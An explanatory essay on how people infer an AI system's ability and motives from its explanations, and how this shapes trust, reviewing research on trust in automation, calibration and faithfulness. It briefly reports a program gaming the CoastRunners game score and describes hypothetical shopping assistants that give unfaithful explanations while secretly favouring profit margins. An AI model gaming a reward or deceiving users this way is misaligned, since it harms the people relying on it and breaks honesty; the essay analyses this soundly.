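# How people infer an AI system's abilities and motives from its explanations, and what those inferences do for trust

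## What trust, ability, motive and explanation mean here

Automated systems that give advice often give reasons for it. A bank's software lists the factors behind a refused loan, and a chatbot built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) can write an account of how it reached an answer. People use these reasons to understand the refusal or the answer, and also to judge how good the system is at the task and whose interests its advice serves. Psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists study these judgments because people rely partly on them when deciding whether to follow a system's advice.

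Suppose a student tells the shopping assistant on an electronics shop's website that she travels by train most days and can spend $1,000. The assistant recommends a $950 laptop and explains that it suits someone who works on the move because it weighs 1.2 kilograms and runs for 14 hours on a charge. Besides learning about the laptop, she may draw two conclusions about the assistant that the explanation doesn't state. She may conclude that it has good information about laptops, because it connected her train journeys with weight and battery life. She may also conclude that it is meant to serve her interests, because it kept to her budget. But if she notices that the laptop is the shop's own brand, she may begin to suspect that the assistant is meant to serve the shop's interests instead.

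### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to depend on a system at some risk, because one expects it to do what one needs. This definition follows *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that it will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Vulnerability means having something to lose, and the buyer risks $950 and a few years with the wrong machine. Being able to predict the other party is not enough for trust. The paper gives the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict what he will do, but they don't want to be vulnerable to him.

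In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, Lee and See (2004) define trust slightly differently, as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They prefer "attitude" to "willingness" to separate trust from the other things that shape an intention to act, such as workload or a person's confidence in her own skill. The disagreement is small, because in both definitions trust comes between what the buyer believes about the assistant and what she then does.

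Reliance is the observable act of following a system or delegating to it, whatever one believes about it. She relies on the assistant when she buys the laptop or lets the assistant place the order. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the system that would make trust in it correct, such as accurate product data and a ranking that serves the buyer. Usage varies, however, and Mayer and colleagues use "trustworthiness" for what the trusting person perceives. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes the qualities of the underlying model, the cues an interface gives about those qualities, and the judgment a user forms. An explanation is one of these cues.

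Any of the three can occur without the others. The buyer may trust the assistant and still not buy, because her university only reimburses purchases from another shop. She may buy without trusting it, because her old laptop died the night before an exam and no other shop delivers by morning. Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, object for this reason to definitions that equate trust with reliance. A full refund guarantee would also make it easier to buy without trust, since it removes most of the risk that trust is needed for. A buyer who had a bad experience elsewhere may ignore an assistant that is excellent and honest, and other buyers may trust one that steers them towards whatever earns the shop most.

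Reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability and on the stakes, which complicates any experiment that counts how often people follow advice. Lee and Moray (1992) proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control based on both their trust in the controller and their confidence in doing the job themselves. A buyer who repairs laptops for a living may ignore an assistant that she trusts quite well. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person takes a risk only when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives, so the same level of trust may be enough for a $20 mouse but not for a $950 laptop.

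### Ability and motive

Earlier theories had listed up to ten qualities that lead one person to trust another. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity, and noted that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar set: a speaker's intelligence, goodwill and character.

Ability is the set of skills and characteristics that let a party have influence within a particular domain. An assistant with good data on laptops, for example, may have poor data on cameras. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusting person believes that the other party wants to do her good, aside from any profit to itself. Integrity is the other party's adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts. If a firm consistently pursues profit at all costs, a customer who rejects that principle will not credit the firm with integrity.

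The qualities can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues describe a mentor who knows the company well and deals honorably with everyone, but has no particular attachment to a junior employee. An employee who has made a mistake might reasonably not admit it to this mentor. Attachment without ability is not enough either, because a well-meaning mentor who misreads office politics can damage the employee's career.

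Benevolence and integrity are harder to tell apart. Singh and Mayer give an example from mortgage lending. Suppose a bank's AI system favours married applicants over single ones. A married couple who think this unfair would find the system low in integrity but high in benevolence towards them. The student in the laptop example would be in the same position if the assistant quietly gave students a discount paid for by older customers.

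Because a loan applicant has no personal relationship with the bank's software, Singh and Mayer take benevolence to mean care for the applicant and for people like her. They attribute it to the software together with the organisation that deploys it. That seems right for the shop too, because somebody there decided whether the ranking takes profit margins into account. A buyer who asks whom the assistant works for is asking partly about that decision.

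Lee and Moray proposed three bases of trust in machines: performance, process and purpose. Lee and See later defined them and matched them to the qualities Mayer and colleagues had identified in people. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers developed it and whether people are using it as intended.

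| Quality of a person | Basis of trust in a machine | In the laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | The assistant's earlier picks suited the people who bought them |
| Integrity | Process | It compares all models by the same rules, and the buyer finds the rules fair |
| Benevolence | Purpose | The shop built it to match buyers with laptops and not to clear old stock |

Lee and Moray published the machine version three years before Mayer and colleagues published the model for people, so it cannot be an adaptation of that model, although Liao and Sundar describe it as one. The two sets accordingly match only loosely, as reliability shows. Both Lee and See's review and that of Mayer and colleagues discuss Mishra's earlier work on trust among managers, in which reliability is one of four dimensions. Lee and See assign it to performance, the counterpart of ability, while Mayer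 and colleagues treat a lack of it as damage to integrity. A survey finding that an explanation made a system seem "reliable" could therefore be about ability or motive, depending on the scheme and the exact question.

Purpose and benevolence can also differ, since they match only when the designers meant to serve the user. If the shop built the assistant to clear old stock, and customers use it as the shop intended, its purpose is clear but its benevolence towards the buyer is low.

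Motive means what a system's behaviour is directed at, and covers both benevolence and integrity. Whether a machine can have motives of its own is in dispute; Lee and See hold that automation lacks intentions but embodies those of its designers. *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs* (Wang and Benbasat, 2016), a study of online shopping, also groups users' beliefs in a recommendation agent's benevolence and integrity, and contrasts them with belief in its competence. Grouping the two can hide a difference, as the mortgage case shows, because people may judge a system favourably on one and unfavourably on the other. Where a study measured them separately, the separate results are more informative.

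Studies of shopping agents also differ in how they define trust. Wang's *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents* (2005) defines trust in an agent as belief in its competence, benevolence and integrity. A high score on that measure shows that people think well of the agent, but not that they would risk $950 on its advice.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is anything that a system outputs, or that its makers have it display, about why or how it produced a result. It may be local, concerning one result, such as the laptop recommended to a particular buyer, or global, describing how the system works in general. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review written for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, stresses this distinction. It also counts persuasion among the goals of explaining, provided the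 persuasion follows from an understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it can make.

Several kinds of explanation recur in the research. The names of the first three come from *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce* (2007), an experiment for which Wang and Benbasat built a shopping agent to test them. Wang's thesis calls the trade-off type "guidance".

- A how explanation sets out the steps that led to the result: the assistant removed every laptop above $1,000 and sorted the rest by weight and battery life.
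- A why explanation gives the reason for a question or a choice: the assistant asked about travel because a heavy laptop is a nuisance on a daily train journey.
- A trade-off explanation sets out what the buyer gives up for what she gains: a laptop 300 grams lighter would cost her $120 more.
- Stated confidence attaches a degree of certainty to the advice, as when the assistant displays an 85% chance that the laptop will suit her.
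- Highlighted features mark the inputs that counted most, so that "travels by train" appears in colour on the buyer's screen.
- A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer, here perhaps a page comparing four laptops before it names one.
- A post-hoc explanation follows the answer and justifies it: the buyer asks why the assistant chose this laptop, and only then does it generate a reason.

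These kinds overlap. How, why and trade-off explanations differ in content, while reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations differ in when the system writes them, so the same sentence about weight and battery life could be both a how explanation and a post-hoc one. Stated confidence is a borderline case because a bare percentage gives no reason for the result. It belongs on the list because it accompanies a result and describes how the system arrived at it, even if it indicates only how firmly.

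None of the definitions requires an explanation to be true. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. An assistant that ranked laptops by profit margin could still print a fluent paragraph about train journeys, but that explanation would be unfaithful. A buyer can also learn about the assistant from things other than explanations, such as its track record, meaning its observed successes and failures. If she hears that a friend followed its advice twice and regretted it both times, she has learned part of that record.

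### When trust fits the system

People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Human-factors researchers call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. Both are failures of reliance. Misuse may result from overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and disuse may result from distrust, which is trust that falls short of it.

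Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness. In *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) credit the idea to Muir (1987) and describe the ideal as trust that corresponds exactly to the system's objective capabilities and performance. Lee and See use calibration in a narrower sense, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They distinguish it from resolution, which is how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones.

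An example shows why both matter. Suppose that three shops run assistants that pick a suitable laptop for 50, 70 and 90 of every 100 buyers, and that the number of suitable picks a customer expects is a crude measure of trust. One customer expects 68, 70 and 72. Her average is exactly right, but her resolution is poor, because she expects the best assistant to make only 4 more suitable picks than the worst, when it actually makes 40 more. Another customer expects 30, 50 and 70. He judges the differences between the assistants correctly but expects 20 too few suitable picks from each. An explanation that simply increased trust would help him but not her, because she needs something that lets her tell the assistants apart.

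In their diagram of calibration, Lee and See label one axis as both the automation's capability and its trustworthiness. Equating the two works for an autopilot, because pilots seldom have reason to wonder whose interests it serves, but it works less well for the shop's assistant. A buyer could estimate the assistant's ability to find good laptops perfectly and still trust it too much if the shop has set the ranking to favour its own margins. Calibrated trust in systems of this kind has to depend on motive as well as ability.

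Lee and See add specificity, the degree to which trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the buyer trusts the assistant's figures for weight and battery life, which she can check against the manufacturer's page, but still doubts its choice of laptops to compare. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops during the week when the shop is clearing last year's stock and recovers afterwards. A buyer with low specificity trusts the whole assistant equally all year, so one convincing sentence about battery life may also raise her trust in its prices.

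## Why trust would rest on beliefs about ability and motive

Researchers often assume that explanations make people trust AI systems. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, calls this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis, a term from Kästner and colleagues (2021). *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics, found the same assumption in many papers but no clear results on when explanations build trust, or for whom. Kästner and colleagues suggest that experiments disagree partly because an explanation can expose a fault the user would otherwise have missed, giving the user reason not to trust the system.

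The hypothesis leaves out how an explanation would lead to trust. People's beliefs about the system's ability and motives could be the missing step, and they would account for losses of trust as well as gains.

1. To depend on a system sensibly, a person must expect it both to be able to do the task and to aim at the right thing.
2. The outcomes she can observe often leave one or both of these unknown.
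3. Explanations supply evidence about both.
4. So the conclusions she draws from explanations about ability and motive can support her trust.

### Why ability is not enough

Suppose the student is deciding whether to let the shop's assistant choose and order her laptop. A suitable laptop would save her 10 hours of comparing models. An unsuitable one would cost her 20 hours, because she would have to send it back and start again. She gets a suitable laptop only if the assistant is able to find one and is aiming to find one for her, and not to raise the shop's margins. She puts the probability that it is able at 0.9 and the probability that it has the right aim at 0.6, and she sees no connection between the two. The probability that both hold is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the expected value of delegating is

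0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 20 = −3.8 hours.

She should choose the laptop herself. Delegating breaks even when the probability that both conditions hold is two thirds, since 10 × 2/3 = 20 × 1/3. Better product data would not change her decision, because even if she were certain of the assistant's ability, the joint probability would rise only to 0.6 and she would still expect to lose 2 hours. Her decision would also be the same if ability and aim were not independent. With these two estimates, the joint probability must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and she would expect to lose time throughout that range.

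The calculation treats every failure as equally harmful, so it understates the harm an able assistant with the wrong aim can do. An assistant that is bad at raising margins might recommend almost anything, and she would send it back. A better one might find a laptop whose faults appear only after the return period ends. If she earns $12 an hour, she loses about 80 hours' pay on a $950 laptop she cannot return. The table uses that figure for an able assistant with the wrong aim and compares two levels of ability, keeping the probability of the right aim at 0.6.

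| Case | Value in hours | Probability if ability is 0.5 | Probability if ability is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, right aim | +10 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Unable, right aim | −20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Able, wrong aim | −80 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Unable, wrong aim | −20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Expected value | | −23 | −25.4 |

More ability makes delegating to an AI system worse when the harm it adds if the system's aim is wrong outweighs the good it adds if the aim is right.

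Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a real case in which a program learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. It found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, and it never finished the course. They expect such failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI systems grow more powerful, but they do not test this.

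The simple calculation does not require separate beliefs about ability and aim, however, because it uses only the probability that both conditions hold. If the student knew that the assistant finds a suitable laptop for 54 of every 100 customers like her, she would get −3.8 hours without considering either one. Separate beliefs become useful when circumstances change. If she wants a camera next, and the shop has poor data on cameras, she should lower her estimate of the assistant's ability but not of its aim. When the shop is clearing last year's stock, she should do the reverse.

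### How people used the two beliefs in an experiment

Experiments can test whether people keep beliefs about ability and motive separate. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) recruited 400 people online for a game in which they could delegate decisions to a simulated drone. Half believed a robot would make the decisions and half believed another player would, but the same software made them for both groups.

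Each participant encountered one of four versions of the drone. The high-capability versions succeeded 100% of the time in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The low-capability versions succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. At each capability level, one version was risk-averse and the other was risk-seeking, going where there were more targets even when failure was likely.

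In the first task, the drone searched for targets at either a safe or a risky location. Participants said which location they would pick and which they thought the drone would pick. They then either let the drone decide or gave up three points to overrule it. After seeing the result, they rated the drone's skill, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it. They did this five times. They then did a mapping task and a firefighting task without seeing the results. Mapping required the same skill as searching (taking photographs in various weather conditions), but the choice was between wide coverage and high accuracy. Firefighting required a different skill, but the choice was again between a safe and a risky location.

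Participants formed beliefs about the drones' capability and taste for risk from what they saw. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capability of the high-capability drones at 0.52 on average and that of the others at 0.29. They rated the risk-seeking drones' taste for risk at 0.66 and the risk-averse drones' at 0.42.

Among the 200 participants who believed they were dealing with a robot, higher ratings of capability and intention were both associated with higher trust. The regression coefficients were 0.42 for capability and 0.18 for intention, so a drone rated 10 points higher on a 100-point scale got about 4.2 more points of trust if the rating was for capability and about 1.8 more if it was for intention. "Intention" in this model means only the drone's apparent taste for risk, so the coefficients don't show that motive matters less than half as much as ability. A participant can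 think a drone is reckless without thinking it is on her side.

The decisions to delegate bear more directly on motive, because the effect of the drone's apparent aim depended on whether it matched the participant's own. When a drone seemed 10 points more risk-seeking, the odds of choosing it were about 16% lower among participants who would have picked the safer location themselves, and about 24% higher among those who would have picked the riskier one. Both figures follow from the coefficients that Xie and colleagues report, with the other ratings held constant.

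The two beliefs also carried over to new tasks separately. A smaller change in ratings between two tasks means that more of the belief carried over. Ratings of capability changed by 0.14 on average between searching and mapping, which needed the same skill, and by 0.17 between searching and firefighting, which did not. Ratings of risk-taking changed by 0.16 between searching and firefighting, which both involved risk, and by 0.22 between searching and mapping, although one sentence in the paper reverses this result. Both differences are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if people store the two beliefs separately.

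Xie and colleagues then compared several statistical models of the decision to delegate, using the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises poor fit and needless complexity. Statisticians usually treat a difference of 10 points as strong evidence for the better-scoring model. A model that used overall trust alone scored 82 points worse than the full model. Leaving intention out of the full model made the score 84 points worse, and leaving out capability made it 39 points worse. A single rating of trust therefore left out much of what people used in deciding.

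Ratings and decisions also differed in another way. Participants who believed that a person was making the drone's choices reported more trust, and a closer match with their own preferences, than those who believed a robot was making them, but they did not delegate significantly more often.

Participants in this experiment received no explanations and inferred the drone's capability and intention from its choices and results. The findings therefore support premise 1, that people need both beliefs when they depend on a system, but leave open whether explanations can supply them. The support is partial because the premise is about deciding sensibly, while the experiment shows only how people decide. Still, participants handed over control more readily to a drone whose aims matched theirs, which agrees with the premise's main point.

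### What outcomes leave unknown

The same experiment might seem to count against premise 2, that outcomes often leave ability or aim unknown. At the end of the game, participants chose one of four descriptions of the drone, such as "highly capable but conservative". In the robot group, 52.5% to 70% chose correctly, depending on the version, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most of them had learned both the drone's ability and its aim from five rounds of its behaviour.

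The game made this unusually easy, though. The drone's choice of location showed how much risk it would take, the result showed its skill, and the questionnaire offered only four possibilities. Even so, many people misjudged the low-capability, risk-averse drone, which succeeded more often than its skill would suggest because it kept to safe locations. Of those who thought a person was controlling it, 52.5% judged it highly capable and risk-averse, and only 25% identified it correctly. A shopping assistant that recommends only well-known models might gain a reputation for good judgement in the same way.

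Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the ambiguity is much more general. They study how a program could infer what a human wants from their behaviour, which they explain using a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives the value that the person attaches to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, with whatever skill, errors and biases the person has. If π is the person's behaviour in every situation, p and R are compatible with it when p(R) = π.

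Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever reward function it is given. So even complete knowledge of how someone behaves cannot rule out any aim without an assumption about how that person reasons.

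The theorem concerns human preferences, but the same reasoning applies to software. Suppose the shop's assistant always recommends the laptop with the highest margin. It may aim for high margins and be perfectly able to achieve them. It may aim for low margins and always do the exact opposite of what would achieve them. It may have no aim and just produce these recommendations. Or it may aim to suit the buyer and fail in a way that happens to favour the shop. All four explanations fit everything anyone could observe.

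Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't rule out the absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account, and by that measure accounts like the first three are among the simplest available. Any sensible account also has an about equally simple counterpart with the opposite reward function. Program length depends on the computer language, so they call these results "semi-formal" and claim them only for reasonable languages. Choosing between the accounts requires what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about someone's aims or reasoning that observation cannot supply. They conclude that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree on when another person is being irrational.

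It can be reasonable to infer aims from behaviour despite this result. The student can reasonably dismiss the assistant that fails only in ways that favour the shop, because she knows how shops make money. But she did not get that knowledge from the recommendations, and without such knowledge she can't infer the aim from outcomes alone.

The theorem can apply to explanations too, because an assistant's explanation is part of its behavior, and a designer could combine any text with any aim. A buyer learns something from the explanation only if it depends on how the assistant actually chose.

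### What an explanation can add

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), makes this kind of dependence central to trust. It treats trust as always concerning a contract, meaning a particular thing the system is supposed to do, such as give accurate answers or not discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if this trustworthiness causes it, so changing the system's capability would change the trust.

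They illustrate unwarranted trust with a user who trusts a system because its screen design is polished. Polished designs and accurate models tend to go together, because large budgets pay for both. But her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because she would go on trusting the system if the model got worse. The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust before and after making the system worse or better. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

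Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from observing a system's reasoning, so explanations can produce it. Extrinsic trust comes from observing the system's behaviour, such as its track record. A patient's trust in a doctor might be intrinsic if the doctor cites respectable studies, or extrinsic if the doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses.

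Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the system really reasons, and that this reasoning match her own idea of how one ought to reason about the task. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. But if the tree addresses a specialised medical problem, she gains no intrinsic trust from reading it, because she doesn't know which questions a good specialist would ask. She need not understand everything, though. A patient who cannot follow the studies her doctor cites can still see that they are respectable and that they support the doctor's claims.

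An explanation can be valuable even when a system's overall record is poor, because it can show people when to depend on the system. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation could reveal. In the laptop example, suppose that half the assistant's customers are students and half are film editors, and that it finds a suitable laptop for 90% of the students and 10% of the editors. Its overall success rate is 50%, which is below the two-thirds break-even point, so a customer who knows only that figure should not delegate. Now suppose the assistant explains that it compares weight and battery life and ignores graphics performance. A student can see that this suits her. If she is right that her chance of success is 0.9, delegating is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 hours to her. An editor can see that he should look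 elsewhere.

That example is about ability, but a contract can also cover motive. For instance, the contract might be that the assistant will rank laptops only by how well they suit the buyer. An explanation revealing that the assistant also ranks by profit margin would show that it breaks this contract, however good its product data. Premise 3 therefore holds only if the explanation reports how the system really works and the user knows enough to judge what it reports.

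### The case for relying on the track record

Those conditions are demanding, and some philosophers think users can do without explanations. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, consider a physician who uses an AI system for diagnosis. They provisionally equate a system's trustworthiness with its reliability. On their account, someone trusts a system in the full sense when she believes it is trustworthy and, because of that belief, checks it little or not at all. To support the physician's trust, an explanation would therefore have to help justify her belief that the system is reliable and also justify her in checking it less.

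Ferrario and Loi think explanations neither justify trust in an AI system nor lead people to rely on it without checking. Testers can establish how reliable a diagnostic system is by comparing its answers with known diagnoses, without understanding how it reaches them. Explanations may help developers find bugs, but tests of the repaired system, not the explanations, justify trust in it. A physician who studies an explanation before accepting a diagnosis is also checking the system, which on their definition is the opposite of trusting it. They add that people would not be justified in regarding an explainable model that has had a few tests as more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more cases and more varied ones.

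They do find a use for explanations when a patient has to trust a physician and an AI system working together. In their example, a dermatologist and an image classifier disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule the classifier because it is more accurate on average than dermatologists with her experience. She then sees an explanation highlighting the parts of the image that contributed most to its prediction. They are far from the lesion, so she follows her own judgement. If explanations often help physicians catch errors in this way, they make the pair more reliable and give the patient more reason to trust it.

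The argument about checking depends on how one defines trust. If trust is a willingness to depend on a system whether or not one can monitor it, as in the model of Mayer and colleagues, the dermatologist can read an explanation and then trust the classifier on the next image. The example also shows that explanations give the reader evidence about when the system is right. Premise 3 claims nearly the same thing, even if Ferrario and Loi would not call the result her trust in the AI.

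Their argument about testing is harder to answer. If testers have tried a system on many cases like the user's, she has little need to infer its ability from what it says about itself. But she can learn about its motive from their count of successes only if they counted the right things. Physicians, patients and developers largely agree on what makes a cancer diagnosis correct. A shop, by contrast, may count a recommendation as a success whenever the customer buys the laptop and keeps it. Its assistant could succeed 95% of the time by that measure while steering students towards laptops that cost $200 more than they needed to spend. Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that tests support extrinsic trust only if the measure of success represents the contract the user cares about.

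### Trust as a substitute for explanation

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, give a different reason for relying on track records. They argue that people sometimes need trust because they cannot get an explanation that works, even from an honest and willing source. Most authors suppose instead that people trust a system once they understand it.

One model represents what each party knows as a network of concepts. To explain a new idea, the explainer must find a concept the listener already has and build a path from there to the new idea. She doesn't know which concepts they share, so she has to try them one after another. In the simplest version of the model, every concept in her network connects directly to every other. If she knows N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, she needs N / (K + 1) attempts on average. If she knows 300 concepts,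 she needs 30 attempts when 9 are shared and 10 when 29 are shared.

Each attempt at an explanation takes time, and a failure can make both parties less hopeful about the next one. Suppose they initially consider every possible amount of overlap equally likely. The first attempt then has an even chance of success, but if it fails, the second has only about a one in three chance. If the time each attempt takes offsets 40% of the benefit of a successful explanation, they should try once and then give up, although the next concept might have worked. When both are fairly sure from the outset that they have a certain amount in common, a few failures discourage them less and they keep trying longer.

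Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to explain a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to a doctor during a clinical consultation. The engineer would do well to start with second opinions, which the doctor knows about, but may start with the mathematics instead and run out of time.

People then have to reject advice that may be valuable or accept it on trust. Truong and colleagues recommend that developers build verifiable track records in particular domains, much as calculators earned trust by being consistently right. They consider this second best, because someone who accepts a result without understanding it cannot easily adapt it or pass it on. They also warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, and that people may then stop asking for genuine ones.

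However, their model describes failure to explain a subject, and a person can learn about a system without fully understanding the subject it is explaining. The patient who could not follow the medical studies still learned something about the doctor. The model also assumes that both parties want the explanation to succeed, and Truong and colleagues say that machines have no incentive to withhold information. This leaves out motive, but a shop may well prefer that its assistant not mention profit margins. Trust that replaces an explanation still needs its own grounds, so the question is again how much a track record can show.

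### Where a track record runs out

Past results are least informative about new tasks, rare cases and aims that conflict with the user's only later. Jacovi and colleagues point out that tests support extrinsic trust only as far as the tested cases resemble the ones to come. People seem to allow for this. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues showed 32 people a household robot and a simulated self-driving car succeeding or failing at two tasks, then asked how far they trusted each machine with other tasks. On a seven-point scale, trust in the household robot differed by an average of only 0.28 points between the observed tasks and a new task of the same kind. The difference was 1.78 points when the new task was of another kind, such as finding its way around a room instead of picking up objects. Soh and colleagues measured only trust in what the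 robots could do and assumed that the robots were not deceptive, so their results don't show how beliefs about motive would carry over to new tasks.

A record of 300 purchases without a disaster can't reassure a buyer much about rare disasters. If an assistant makes a disastrous recommendation once in every 1,000 purchases, the chance of 300 purchases without one is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%. An explanation might warn the buyer better if it revealed the cause in advance, for instance that the assistant never checks whether a manufacturer has recalled a model.

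Different aims are hardest to detect from a track record when they lead to the same behavior at first and diverge only later. Suppose one assistant ranks laptops by how well they suit the buyer and another ranks them by the shop's profit margin. For two years, the laptops that suit students best also earn the shop the most, so both assistants make the same recommendations and build the same excellent record. Nobody could tell them apart by studying those recommendations. Then the shop overorders a heavy model and raises its margin, and the second assistant starts recommending it to people who travel by train.

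To learn how each assistant ranked laptops, the buyer needed a faithful global explanation, one that accurately stated the ranking rule. During those two years, both assistants could have said truthfully that the recommended laptop weighs 1.2 kilograms and runs for 14 hours without revealing the rule. If the second assistant had falsely claimed to ignore margins, its recommendations after the overorder would have given her reason to doubt the claim, but by then some students would already own the heavy laptop.

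## Whether a machine has motives that a user could infer

We credit a computer program with an aim when we say that one assistant aims to suit buyers and another to raise the shop's margins. Some philosophers consider this a mistake, and others consider it a useful way of speaking. Still others attribute the aim to the company that built or installed the program. If the student notices that the assistant keeps favouring laptops with high margins, what she has found out and whom she should blame depend on which view is right.

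### Relying on a machine without trusting it

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people, which means depending on their goodwill, from merely relying on them, which can mean depending on their habits, fears or self-interest. Reliance in her sense is a kind of dependence, not just the act of following advice. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. In a later lecture, *Trust*, Baier says that trust involves believing in someone's goodwill and competence, which roughly correspond to motive and ability.

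In one of Baier's examples, customers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard the food on his shelves against poisoners. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't conflict with his profits. The laptop buyer can similarly rely on the shop's dislike of returns to keep it from recommending laptops that break within a week, but this won't keep it from recommending one that works well and costs $150 more than she needed to spend.

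Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the distinction to AI. On Ryan's definition, someone who trusts another party is confident that it will do something, believes it competent, is vulnerable to what it does and may feel betrayed if it fails. She also believes that it has the right kind of motive, either goodwill towards her or a commitment to what it ought to do. AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. But Ryan argues that a program cannot have the right motive or betray anyone, because it feels nothing for the person who depends on it and cannot bear moral responsibility for its actions. Ryan compares this to an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him without trusting him. Similarly, eBay's users rely on its algorithms to show them related products, but they can trust only the company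 and the people who work there.

On this view, the student may be disappointed in the assistant, as she might be in a broken lift, but only the shop can betray her. Ryan wants to keep this distinction because calling the software trustworthy would divert responsibility from the people who develop and use it. For example, a shop manager could then blame "the AI" for choosing an overpriced laptop.

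The argument is a strong one against crediting software with goodwill, but it doesn't answer most of the student's question. Ryan allows that engineers may program AI to have motivational states and denies only that it feels anything. The student wants to know whether the ranking gives weight to margins, which a program can do without feeling. So a machine can have a motive, and even be benevolent, without caring about her.

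*Beyond the algorithm* describes an account by Simion and Kelp that doesn't require goodwill either. They hold that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. An AI system's obligations come from the function its designers intended and from functions it has acquired through a history of successful performance. If the shop designed the high-margin assistant to raise margins, and it has done so for two years, it fulfils both kinds of function and seems to count as highly trustworthy while costing its users money. To avoid this result, Simion and Kelp would have to show that the assistant also has obligations to the buyer.

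### Attributing aims to predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) offers a way to discuss a machine's aims without first deciding whether it has feelings. Páez, in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, summarises taking the intentional stance as attributing to something the mental states that it would be rational for it to have, given its behaviour, context and needs. The attribution is justified because it predicts what the thing will do.

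The student might suppose that the assistant wants high margins and knows what the shop earns on each laptop. She could then predict that it will leave out a cheap laptop on which the shop earns almost nothing, even if that laptop would suit her. If such predictions come true more often than predictions based on supposing that it wants to find her a suitable laptop, she has good reason to think it wants high margins.

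Páez objects that nobody has given a satisfactory account of the rationality this requires. People sometimes do what they know is bad for them, and others explain it by attributing an irrational desire. AI systems that learn from data can also depart from rationality and inherit the biases of the people who train them. An assistant might, because of an accident in its data, push high-margin laptops only on customers who mention a university. A buyer who assumed it was pursuing margins rationally would predict its behaviour badly. She could still attribute a narrower, odder aim to it, but she would have to discover that aim from its recommendations, because assuming rationality would not lead her to it.

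Correct predictions also don't settle the assistant's motive, because of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved. An assistant that tried to suit buyers but always failed in the shop's favour would fit the same predictions. With better engineering, an assistant that pursued margins would raise them further, while one that tried to suit buyers would start finding better laptops for students. Buyers cannot test this, so they need to know something about who built the assistant and why.

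### Looking to the developer

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, written at Google and Google DeepMind, argue that users trust both an assistant and its developers. Trust in either depends on competence and on alignment with the user's values and interests, which covers both benevolence and integrity. A trustworthy assistant can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its users. Developers need the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to align it.

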